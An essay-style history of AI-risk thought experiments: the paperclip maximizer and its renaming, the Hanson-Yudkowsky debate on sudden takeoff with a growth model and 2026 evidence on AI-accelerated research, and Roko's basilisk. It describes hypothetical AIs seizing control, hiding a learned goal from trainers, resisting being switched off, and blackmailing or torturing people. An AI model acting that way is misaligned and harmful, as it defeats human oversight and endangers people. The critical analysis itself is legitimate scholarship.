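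In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) modelled a paperclip AI that could gain power only by allowing a more capable system to develop. The AI would then face the same problem that people face with AI, because the more capable system might take the resources for itself. It might therefore prefer to remain weak and make fewer paperclips. The result holds only for certain ways of designing self-improvement. It would not apply to a machine that could make itself more capable and be sure of keeping its goal.

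Finally, the machine must be powerful enough to win. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rivals and could defeat any attempt to stop it. One LessWrong critic called the paperclip maximizer a straw man because it could never compete with agents that had more sensible goals, and so could succeed only if it was already in sole control. Another member replied that everyone who discussed it was assuming sole control. That is true of most of the discussion, but if sole control is assumed, the example is no evidence for it.

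LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* says that an AI of modest general intelligence might seize control with one narrow trick in a world that had already handed most of its work to machines. This version of the story was meant to depend less on a sudden leap in ability. The rest of the argument is much weaker without the premise that the AI could seize control. A paperclip maximizer that people could easily switch off would be a nuisance, and it might well cooperate for as long as they could switch it off.

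### Asking for exactly one million

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that asking for fewer paperclips could still end in catastrophe. He considered a machine with the goal of making exactly one million, so that extra clips would count as failure. He thought the danger would remain because the machine could never be completely certain that it had succeeded.

Suppose the machine assigns a value of 1 to the outcome if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 if not. It makes them, counts them and concludes that the chance of an error is one in a million, so the expected value of stopping is 0.999999. If a second count would reduce the chance of error to one in a billion, the expected value of counting again is 0.999999999. The gain is slightly less than one millionth, but the machine loses nothing by pursuing it, because its goal gives no weight to the steel, electricity or cities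 it might use up.

After making a million paperclips and counting them twice, an AI can inspect every clip for defects, then build more computers to check whether it has misunderstood something. Bostrom pointed out that it could always assign some probability to "having merely hallucinated making the million paperclips". Each check removes some of the doubt but never all of it, so continuing may always look slightly better than stopping.

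A penalty for using resources would change the calculation. If every check subtracted 0.00001 units of value, the second count would no longer be worth making. But the designers would then have to set a penalty for everything the machine might use or damage, and the machine could use or damage whatever they forgot without penalty. They could instead tell it to stop when it was, say, 99 percent sure. Bostrom thought this might not be enough either. A plan to take over the world and then make a million paperclips also passes a 99 percent test, and the goal gives the machine no reason to prefer a modest plan.

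The example is a good argument against assuming that a limited goal will produce limited behaviour. It applies to machines that pursue every available gain in expected value, however small. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether real AI systems will work that way.

### Three readings of the same story

By 2014 people were using the paperclip maximizer to warn about three different mistakes.

| Reading | What people wanted | Where the paperclip goal comes from | Would a perfectly written goal prevent it? |
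|---|---|---|---|
| Literal order | Some paperclips | The machine takes its instructions at face value | Yes |
| Wrong specification | Something good | The designers write down a goal that fails to capture what they want | Yes |
| Unchosen goal | Something good | Training produces a goal that nobody wrote | No |

In the most popular version, the AI takes an order literally. TDWI, which credits Bostrom, starts with an AI "given a single goal", and Wikipedia describes one "tasked with manufacturing paperclips". Listeners tend to object that nobody would be foolish enough to give such an order, or that a machine intelligent enough to conquer the world would understand what its owner meant. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* largely attacks imaginary AIs of this kind, which know that their makers meant something else and carry on regardless.

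Language models have made the objection more persuasive. In an interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Patel said that GPT-4 "doesn't seem like a paperclipper thing", since it understands human values and can explain why nobody should turn the galaxy into paperclips. This is good evidence against the fear that AI will be too literal-minded to understand a request, but weaker evidence about what goals a more powerful system would have.

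Bostrom's second passage from 2003 fits the wrong-specification reading best. AI researchers now call this kind of mistake an outer alignment failure, meaning that the goal the designers set differs from what they want. Yudkowsky had used the smiling faces in his reply to Hibbard to make a similar point about an apparently benevolent goal. Paperclips are a less natural example, because it is hard to see how an attempt to describe human welfare would produce the goal of making paperclips.

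Yudkowsky says he meant the paperclip maximizer to illustrate a goal that its designers didn't choose. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, in which designers train a system towards one goal but it ends up with another. They usually compare it to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want sweet food and sex, and many use contraception. In one account, Yudkowsky imagined a company that trains an AI to obey people safely. Its programmers find and remove six bad goals, but miss a seventh because the system has learned to hide it. Much later, after many further changes, whatever best satisfies that goal might happen to be a molecule shaped like a paperclip.

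On this reading, the paperclip stands for anything worthless. In the podcast, Yudkowsky said it had to be worthless even from a very open-minded point of view, so that nobody could hope the machine had discovered some higher value in it. He complained that the idea "got a little bit distorted in being whispered on" and became a story about a factory AI that takes over the universe. He said the first general AI would come from a laboratory trying to build one, and that its makers would not be "dumb enough" to ask it for paperclips.

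Bostrom had helped spread the factory version. In *Superintelligence*, he describes an AI that manages production in a factory and is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so readers who repeated this version were reporting him accurately. On Twitter in October 2022, Yudkowsky again complained about the misunderstanding. A reader asked on LessWrong how the metaphor could be wrong when nearly every introduction to AI risk used it, and another member wondered why Yudkowsky had not objected much earlier.

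His claim about what he originally meant is plausible, but the surviving evidence for it is thin. The 2003 remark fits all three readings because it leaves out where the goal came from. By 2006 he was certainly worried that training could teach a machine the wrong rule, as his story of the neural network and the tanks shows. The term "inner alignment" dates from 2019, so anyone who applies it to the original example is describing that example in later terms.

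### Renaming the machine

LessWrong's wiki revised its account of both the thought experiment's lesson and who invented it. In September 2020 the page was still titled "Paperclip Maximizer" and credited Bostrom with the first description. By April 2023 it was titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, and the machine's goal had become "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Nobody would ask a machine to make squiggles, so the new name at least rules out the reading in which the machine follows a human order too literally.

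The page's edit history on LessWrong shows how credit for the scenario changed. One editor changed the credit from Bostrom to "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom", dated to around 2003. Another then changed it to Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list. There is good evidence for the message, since anyone can read it, but it doesn't show that he was the first to describe the scenario in any detail. Bostrom's phrase about transforming "first all of earth" stayed in the text throughout.

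A new historical note said that the "originally intended lesson" had been inner alignment failure. A later editor changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. The change corrected the earlier wording, which had presented his later testimony as a fact about 2003. Other edits made the wiki's own argument more cautious. According to the 2020 text, human values "don't spontaneously emerge" in a generic optimization process. The 2023 text described their emergence as unlikely, with a footnote acknowledging that it might be possible.

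The new name has not replaced the old one. The revised page still explained that the machine would seek more intelligence to make more paperclips. In October 2025 LessWrong also had a separate page called "Paperclip maximizer", the one with Yudkowsky's formal definition. Some members had objected to the renaming because they thought the paperclip story, whatever its origin, had become a distinct idea with its own lessons. They had a point, since the million-paperclip argument, for instance, is about a goal that somebody chose.

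### Clippy

On LessWrong the paperclip maximizer was also a long-running joke and a useful opponent in thought experiments. In September 2008, Yudkowsky used one in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on Overcoming Bias. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Yudkowsky thought that people who imagine two human prisoners can't help caring a little about both, so he replaced one player with a paperclip maximizer. The two sides competed for a substance that could either save billions of human lives or make a few paperclips. Here the maximizer served as an agent for whom the reader would feel no sympathy, rather than as a warning about AI design.

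Somebody then opened a LessWrong account called Clippy, after the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in old versions of Microsoft Office, and wrote comments in character as a paperclip maximizer. Other members played along, and one teased Clippy that a paperclip is "just a staple that can't commit". Another long exchange was about whether paperclips are sentient, and whether a plastic object of the same shape would be too.

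The joke preserved the idea of orthogonality well. Clippy could argue clearly, follow the site's customs and know a great deal about people while wanting nothing except paperclips. But it had no power beyond typing comments, so it had to persuade people, which made it polite and rather likeable. Newcomers who discovered the paperclip maximizer through Clippy learned that strange goals were possible before they learned why anyone feared them. In a May 2012 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited the paperclip maximizer to Yudkowsky and took a similar view of its character. He thought calling such a machine a psychopath was as odd as calling a nuclear weapon one, because human norms had never applied to it.

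### Universal Paperclips

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game. The player is the AI and starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time. Soon the player can add computing power, trade on the stock market and buy machines that do the clicking. The AI earns the trust it needs to expand by giving humanity gifts, such as a cure for cancer. Eventually it releases a fleet of "hypnodrones" and no longer needs human consent. It then takes the Earth apart and sends self-copying probes into space, until it has turned the whole universe into about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

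The game teaches instrumental convergence better than most essays do. Players discover that money, trust and computing power are worth having as they try to make more paperclips. They rarely feel malice towards the humans, who stop mattering to the score. Lantz also included a problem that the usual story omits. As they copy themselves, some of the probes drift away from the original goal and go to war with the rest, which is close to the difficulty that Gans described a few months later.

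But the game doesn't show where the goal came from. It begins with a business that makes paperclips and a player who accepts the job, so players learn the factory version. In the 2018 podcast, Yudkowsky called it "a lovely online game" but immediately complained that the story behind it missed his main points. Business Insider used the game to introduce its readers to Bostrom's argument, and described the machine in it as a paperclip maker with no explicit instruction to be "pro-human".

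At least one retelling reverses the lesson. In *Let's make paperclips!*, a post on a computer scientist's blog, Arun suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It would need vast amounts of steel, better mining, new sources of energy and expeditions to other planets. The post presents as good news the same pursuit of resources that instrumental convergence predicts. But people would benefit only if they were still alive and had some share in the results, and nothing in the original machine's goal would lead it to give them one.

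### Companies as paperclip maximizers

In December 2017, two science fiction writers applied the story to companies. Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, began with Elon Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies also pursue a goal single-mindedly and ignore the damage. He thought that companies, like such an AI, lack insight, which he described as the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense. In his view, Silicon Valley executives imagined superintelligence as a ruthless company because they could not imagine any other way to behave.

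Charles Stross made a related argument that month in a talk at a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He called corporations "slow AIs" and proposed that people could use the history of companies to learn how AI would behave. A company may exist to make cars or software, but it has to make money to survive, so profit comes to dominate its other goals. He described the car industry and the businesses that supply its oil, roads and insurance as something like a paperclip maximizer made of many parts.

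These comparisons keep the original's instrumental convergence and lack of malice, and they add real cases in which an organization pursued a narrow goal and hurt people who had no part in choosing it. But Stross and Chiang dropped the superintelligence, and with it the premise that nobody could stop the machine. Governments can tax a company, fine it or break it up. A company is also made up of people, who can refuse orders and who need air and food themselves.

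Bostrom had considered and rejected the comparison between corporations and superintelligences in his 2003 paper, which also contains the paperclip example. He wrote that corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but that they are too loosely organized to count as single intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a conversation with "the scientific community". Stross could answer that a company can do a great deal of harm without being a superintelligence. That is true, and it supports a case for regulating companies, but it doesn't explain how to give a machine a goal.

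Chiang's essay is partly about motives. If executives project their own habits onto machines, that might explain why they find the story convincing, but it wouldn't make any of the four premises false. His comparison could make the danger seem greater, because the companies he criticized for ignoring harm were among those building advanced AI.

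## The debate over a sudden takeoff

A paperclip maximizer would be a catastrophe only if nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky expected that nobody could, because he thought the first AI able to redesign itself might go from below human ability to far above it before any rival caught up. Hanson, his fellow blogger on Overcoming Bias, thought this very unlikely. They argued about it on the blog in June 2008, more fully from that November, and in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

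MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free ebook that Haggstrom (2013) puts at 730 pages. It also contains guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. MIRI's web page for the book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, mentions "minor updates", at least one of which changed a term. Yudkowsky's post of 23 June 2008 has "optimization and the singularity" in its original web address, but its title in the book is "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Of the blog comments, the book reprints only those by Hanson and Yudkowsky, so other readers' objections have to be read on the blog.

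### Hanson and the tool company

Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool owns tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep nearly all the improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had caused a large, lasting change in the world's economic growth rate.

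Hanson also gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed as likely as any small group to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools need "thousands of small insights", he wrote, and these usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

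Hanson then listed the conditions that let one competitor finish far ahead. A big lead is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It is less likely if competitors buy from one another, follow the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller advantages over their rivals. Hanson thought these advantages were smaller mainly because information had become far harder to keep from leaking.

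### Yudkowsky and the protected level

Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's case by arguing that the team's output did not do enough to improve the team's own ability. He drew on a theory of what he called optimization, the power to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car will almost certainly not produce a vehicle, but natural selection and human intelligence both produce things about as improbable as a car.

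He distinguished the process that optimizes from the things it improves. Evolution produced cats, but they did not change how evolution works. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains are much the same as those of the first farmers. Each process therefore had a "protected" level that stayed the same while its products improved. An AI that understood its own design would have no such level, because it could also improve the part of itself that made the improvements.

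Yudkowsky thought the past exceptions to gradual progress showed how much a few general insights could do. Cells, DNA and sex changed how natural selection worked, and biologists organize the history of life around them. Yet he considered them the kind of ideas a smart programmer would have in the first ten minutes of thinking about a system. A machine that could find such ideas deliberately would not have to wait for thousands of small contributions from outside.

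He also gave reasons why one project could stay ahead. An AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could defend them against later AIs. Projects with different goals for a superintelligence would also have much less reason to share their work than Engelbart had to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

Yudkowsky did not think every self-modifying program would take off. He thought an AI below some level of ability would achieve nothing by modifying itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He wanted a theory that also explained the failures, such as Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules but eventually stopped improving. Another was the optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code. A compiler run on its own source code becomes faster, but it still makes the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing.

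### What each would accept as evidence

Hanson wanted to test the theory against growth rates. If changes to the protected level mattered most, he argued, the arrival of human culture should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did. By his estimates, the three accelerations were similar in size. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as inventions that changed the protected level. Hanson found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He added that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

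Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict economic growth, and that farming had not occurred to him. He thought population and output were poor measures of how fast designs improve, and preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one. For example, if the number of rabbits is fixed, a new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better can replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls.

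The example of the wolves is a fair objection to Hanson's yardstick, but Hanson had already asked a harder question. He asked why the next change to the protected level should cause an acceleration if past changes hadn't caused the earlier ones. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with no protected level would be unlike anything before it. That may be true, but it also means that history can't confirm his theory. He conceded that his comparisons with evolution were only analogies, good at best for qualitative predictions. Hanson preferred ideas from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, though never on a machine that redesigns itself.

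### A growth model

A simple equation makes the disagreement more exact. Let I be an AI's ability, including its ability to improve AI, and suppose that

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ,

where c is a constant that sets the pace and k measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Each doubling of I then takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the doubling before it. If I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, the results are:

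| k | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | I after 5 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 1,024 | Infinite |
| 2 | 0.5 | Infinite (from year 1) | Infinite |

Growth is slower than exponential when k is below 1 and exponential when k is 1. When k is above 1, I becomes infinite after 1/((k − 1)c) years.

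Yudkowsky's illustration gives k = 1. He described a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed (k = 0), and then one whose speed is proportional to the distance it has travelled, so the distance grows exponentially. His reply to people who expected improvements to become harder and harder also fits k = 1. He pointed out that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and that each step up in intelligence did not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. If constant effort gives steady progress, and the AI's effort rises in proportion to its ability, then its rate of progress is proportional to its ability. For k to be above 1, each unit of effort must also become more productive as the AI improves.

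Researchers could in principle measure the factors that determine k. Economists often write the pace of discovery as c × Rᵃ × Iᵇ, where R is the amount of research effort. The exponent a is below 1 if doubling the effort yields less than double the results, perhaps because researchers duplicate work or wait for the same computers. The exponent b is negative if improvements get harder to find as the technology advances, and positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier. When people do all the research and their number is fixed, k = b. When AI does all of it and R rises in proportion to I, k = a + b. With invented values of a = 0.7 and b = −0.2, full automation raises k from −0.2 to 0.5, a large increase, but not enough for an explosion.

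Automating only part of research limits how much faster the whole can go. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has argued that writing code much faster need not speed up research nearly as much, though he notes that colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, making the coding ten times faster makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding could at most double the pace.

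The value of k also affects whether a leader pulls away. Suppose two projects don't learn from each other and one starts 10 percent ahead, with c still 1 per year. If k is 0.5, the lead shrinks to under 2 percent after ten years, and if k is 1, it stays at 10 percent. If k is 2, the leader is eleven times as capable after 0.9 years. But if the rival can copy the leader's discoveries, it may keep up whatever k is. So Hanson could have accepted a k above 1 for the world as a whole and still denied that one project would take over.

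The equation omits Yudkowsky's threshold, since every AI in it improves at least a little. The speed depends on c as well as k. If k is 1 and c is large enough for ability to double every day, ability grows a billionfold in a month.

### What "foom" left out

Hanson, a critic of the argument for a sudden takeoff, tried and failed to get Yudkowsky to summarize it. On 10 November 2008, he wrote his own summary and called it "AI Go Foom", using a word that sounds like something bursting into flame. In his summary, a machine can rewrite all of its code, so it can improve itself faster than a brain can. Whichever grows faster eventually wins, and a single computer might go from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world in a few days. Hanson asked whether this was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky, who said he was rushed, replied that feeding an AI's output back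 into its own improvement gives a curve that is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM". He did not mention a few days or a single computer.

People later used "foom" for at least two different claims. In the foreword to the 2013 book, it means that AIs can improve their own abilities very quickly. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* likewise uses it as another name for a hard takeoff. In a 2013 Econlib post, an economist uses it in a fuller sense, to mean a sudden jump that gives the first mover a dramatic advantage.

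Hanson had extrapolated from past transitions to an economy that might double every month, and so grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A reader who knows only the shorter definition will wrongly think he expected AI to be slow. The Econlib writer, who agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralized, was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. The two debaters disagreed most about how unevenly the gains would be distributed. The motion for their 2011 debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs.

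Someone who uses the slang "foom" for what an AI will do is turning one side's conclusion into a verb, and a newcomer won't learn from the word that the founder of the blog spent weeks arguing against that conclusion. In a mailing-list thread, the opposing reply would at least have been quoted underneath.

Slang also led people to confuse speed with danger, and Hanson was the first to do so. In one of the November posts he used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't mean this by the word. A mind could be more powerful than everyone else combined and still be Friendly, if it had the right values and didn't kill people or order them around. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. A very fast takeoff could therefore turn out well, while a slow one could end badly if several projects spent ten years building machines with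 the wrong goals. Speed makes a takeoff more dangerous only if someone makes a mistake, because there is then less time to notice and correct it.

### Evidence from AI companies

In 2008 AI systems did little AI research, so the two men had to argue from evolution and economic history. AI companies now use their own systems for a good deal of this research, and people have begun to measure the effect.

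The best recent evidence for Yudkowsky's feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the AI company Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress was about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, using the most aggressive of their models, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

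If k is above 1, growth accelerates as ability rises. A single increase in c would also make progress faster, but the pace need not rise any further after that. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, it further supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

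Google DeepMind's findings favour Hanson. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that people remain involved although AI has automated some of the work. This is roughly what one would expect if the remaining human work limits the pace.

A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take the other side. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. This process is much weaker than Yudkowsky's machine with no protected level, and Engelbart's team did something similar with its own tools. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan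 carried an Arabic version of Stephen Morris's interview with him (2026) under a headline that means "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves", which does not mention the scientists.

Kavukcuoglu's remark is some evidence for the feedback loop, but the October finding deserves more weight because it came from an assessment of the whole research process. Both could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress if improvements are also getting harder to find, or the situation might have changed in a month.

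METR's data on task lengths give each side some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people need for it. On mostly software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. That pace is hard to reconcile with the view that AI would improve at the speed of ordinary industry. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, without the sudden break that Yudkowsky predicted. The trend is only loose evidence about k, because task length may not be proportional to ability, and companies have been adding computers and staff, which would produce growth even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

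In the same METR study, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. This uneven progress looks more like Hanson's accumulation of separate skills than like one insight that improves everything at once.

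Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested the kind of insight that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. They asked AI agents to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This favours Hanson for now. Yudkowsky could answer that an AI just below his threshold would also fail such a test, so the result is weak evidence of what happens above it.

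Events so far support Hanson's view that no single project will leave the others behind. Several leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and none has pulled away from the rest. But they are trying to stop the leaks that his argument relied on. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It and its competitors also use internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Such secrecy would matter most if k is above 1, because a small lead would then grow by itself.

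## Roko's basilisk, from deleted post to press story

In July 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done enough to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but it became one of the site's best-known posts. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile whose glance kills, because anyone who reads it supposedly becomes a target.

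Roko was arguing against building the AI, but press accounts later left many readers thinking he wanted people to help it. The accounts also gave many readers the false impression that LessWrong's members generally believed him.

### The post

Roko's post of 23 July 2010, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", was mostly about donors. The day before, he had written about people who thought the Singularity Institute's work was the most important in the world and felt guilty whether they neglected the cause or their families. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much.

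Roko then raised "the ominous possibility" that even a superintelligence that turned out well might have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. The future might then be wonderful for everyone who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for, say, the less generous half of those who had worked on it. He called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

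Roko offered donors a way out based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which anything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give away the winnings. In some branch the ticket would win, and the donor would have paid in full.

Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In the comments, Roko proposed that the AI's designers replace it with something that could not use threats. Another member pointed out that such threats were more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to raise money, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

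### How the threat was supposed to work

The argument works only if the AI strongly prefers to have been built sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could have saved them would regard each day of delay as a catastrophe. If fear of punishment made it arrive even one day sooner, a strict utilitarian might consider the suffering of a few thousand donors justified.

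The AI also needs some way to influence people who lived before it. For this, Roko borrowed from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma on LessWrong's wiki, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the right choice under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory.

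But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had been developing an alternative called timeless decision theory, which recommends cooperating in such cases because two choices can be linked even if neither causes the other.

The link can hold between players who live at different times. In the wiki's version of Roko's argument, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run later. Alice can read Bob's code, and she sees that he will treat her well if she leaves him a large sum of money and badly if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay before he has done anything. LessWrong members called such bargains "acausal trade" and such threats "acausal blackmail".

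Such a threat works only on people who expect it, so the AI would gain nothing by threatening someone who had never imagined it. Roko thought the AI would concentrate on people who had considered this argument. He added that those who gave more money to escape punishment would make themselves even better targets.

One commenter compared the idea to the images in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", which kill anyone who sees them. Members called it "the Forbidden Post" for some months, until a user named cousin_it called it "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

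Many retellings add that the AI would punish simulated copies of people. If a donor had died by then, the AI would have to reconstruct the donor's mind from whatever traces survived and torture the simulation. The threat would then work only on people who cared about such a copy as they care about themselves. Other versions warn readers that they may already be inside the simulation. Roko did not use that argument, which Stuart Armstrong had posted in February 2010 in a story about a boxed AI.

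### Why the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat

LessWrong commenters raised what is still the main objection to Roko's basilisk. Once the AI exists, torturing someone for having given too little in 2010 can't make it arrive any earlier, and would use up resources that it could put toward its goals.

The reply to this objection is that, by the same reasoning, a player should defect against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice can predict Bob accurately, what he will do affects her decision even though he acts later. Yudkowsky accepted this point in 2014, writing that most theories that let rational agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also weaken the obvious objection to the basilisk.

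Yudkowsky had another objection that doesn't depend on which decision theory is right. The AI would do best if donors believed the threat and it then didn't punish anyone. It therefore has a reason to punish only if donors can tell an AI that would carry out the threat from one that is bluffing. Alice can tell the difference because she has Bob's code. No donor had the code of a superintelligence that nobody knew how to write, and if donors would be equally frightened either way, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

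People can also resolve never to give in to such threats. An AI that predicts them accurately will foresee the refusal and have no reason to threaten them, and one that can't lacks the accurate predictions the argument relies on. This reply is persuasive but isn't a proof. Nobody has shown formally that timeless decision theory or its successors resist all blackmail, or that they give in to any.

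Critics also compare the basilisk to the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because they lose little by believing and risk infinite punishment if they don't. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Likewise, there are many possible AIs, and one might hate existing and punish everyone who helped build it.

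If the harm would be the same in either case, helping reduces a person's expected harm only if an AI that punishes people who did not help is more likely than one that punishes people who did. Without a reason to think it is more likely, the threat gives no reason to help.

One LessWrong commenter replied that the possibilities aren't equally likely, since people's thoughts naturally settle on Roko's version. If H is enormous, even a tiny difference between p and q would matter, so the many-gods objection can't settle the question by arithmetic alone. But to know whether p or q is larger, people would have to know something about the motives of machines that nobody has designed. In 2020 Roko accepted that the objection works against his argument.

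### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky answered the post with a furious comment, partly in capitals, that called Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the machines a motive to follow through. Roko had mentioned that the idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky said he was banning the post to prevent more nightmares and to avoid giving "distant superintelligences" that motive. He doubted, though, that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in such detail would know enough to be in danger.

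According to RationalWiki, the post and the whole discussion were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

On Reddit in 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky called his reaction to Roko's post foolish and explained why he had deleted it. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right, since no AI based on coherent extrapolated volition would torture people. He had been indignant that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly put it on the public internet. He had also feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to keep the post because nobody could benefit from reading any version.

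His 2010 comment supports much of this account. He expected a Friendly AI to protect people by cancelling out blackmail from other machines, so he had evidently not accepted Roko's claim about what a Friendly AI would do. But he also wrote that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things", so readers who concluded in 2010 that he took some form of the danger seriously were right.

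The ban lasted until October 2015, but it failed almost immediately. Late in 2010, a researcher who had discussed the underlying problem with Roko before the post wrote that the deletion had clearly led more people to read the argument. This is often called the Streisand effect. Moderators also removed comments that explained what was wrong with the argument, so frightened members had trouble finding reassurance. One angry user threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a post disappeared, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely.

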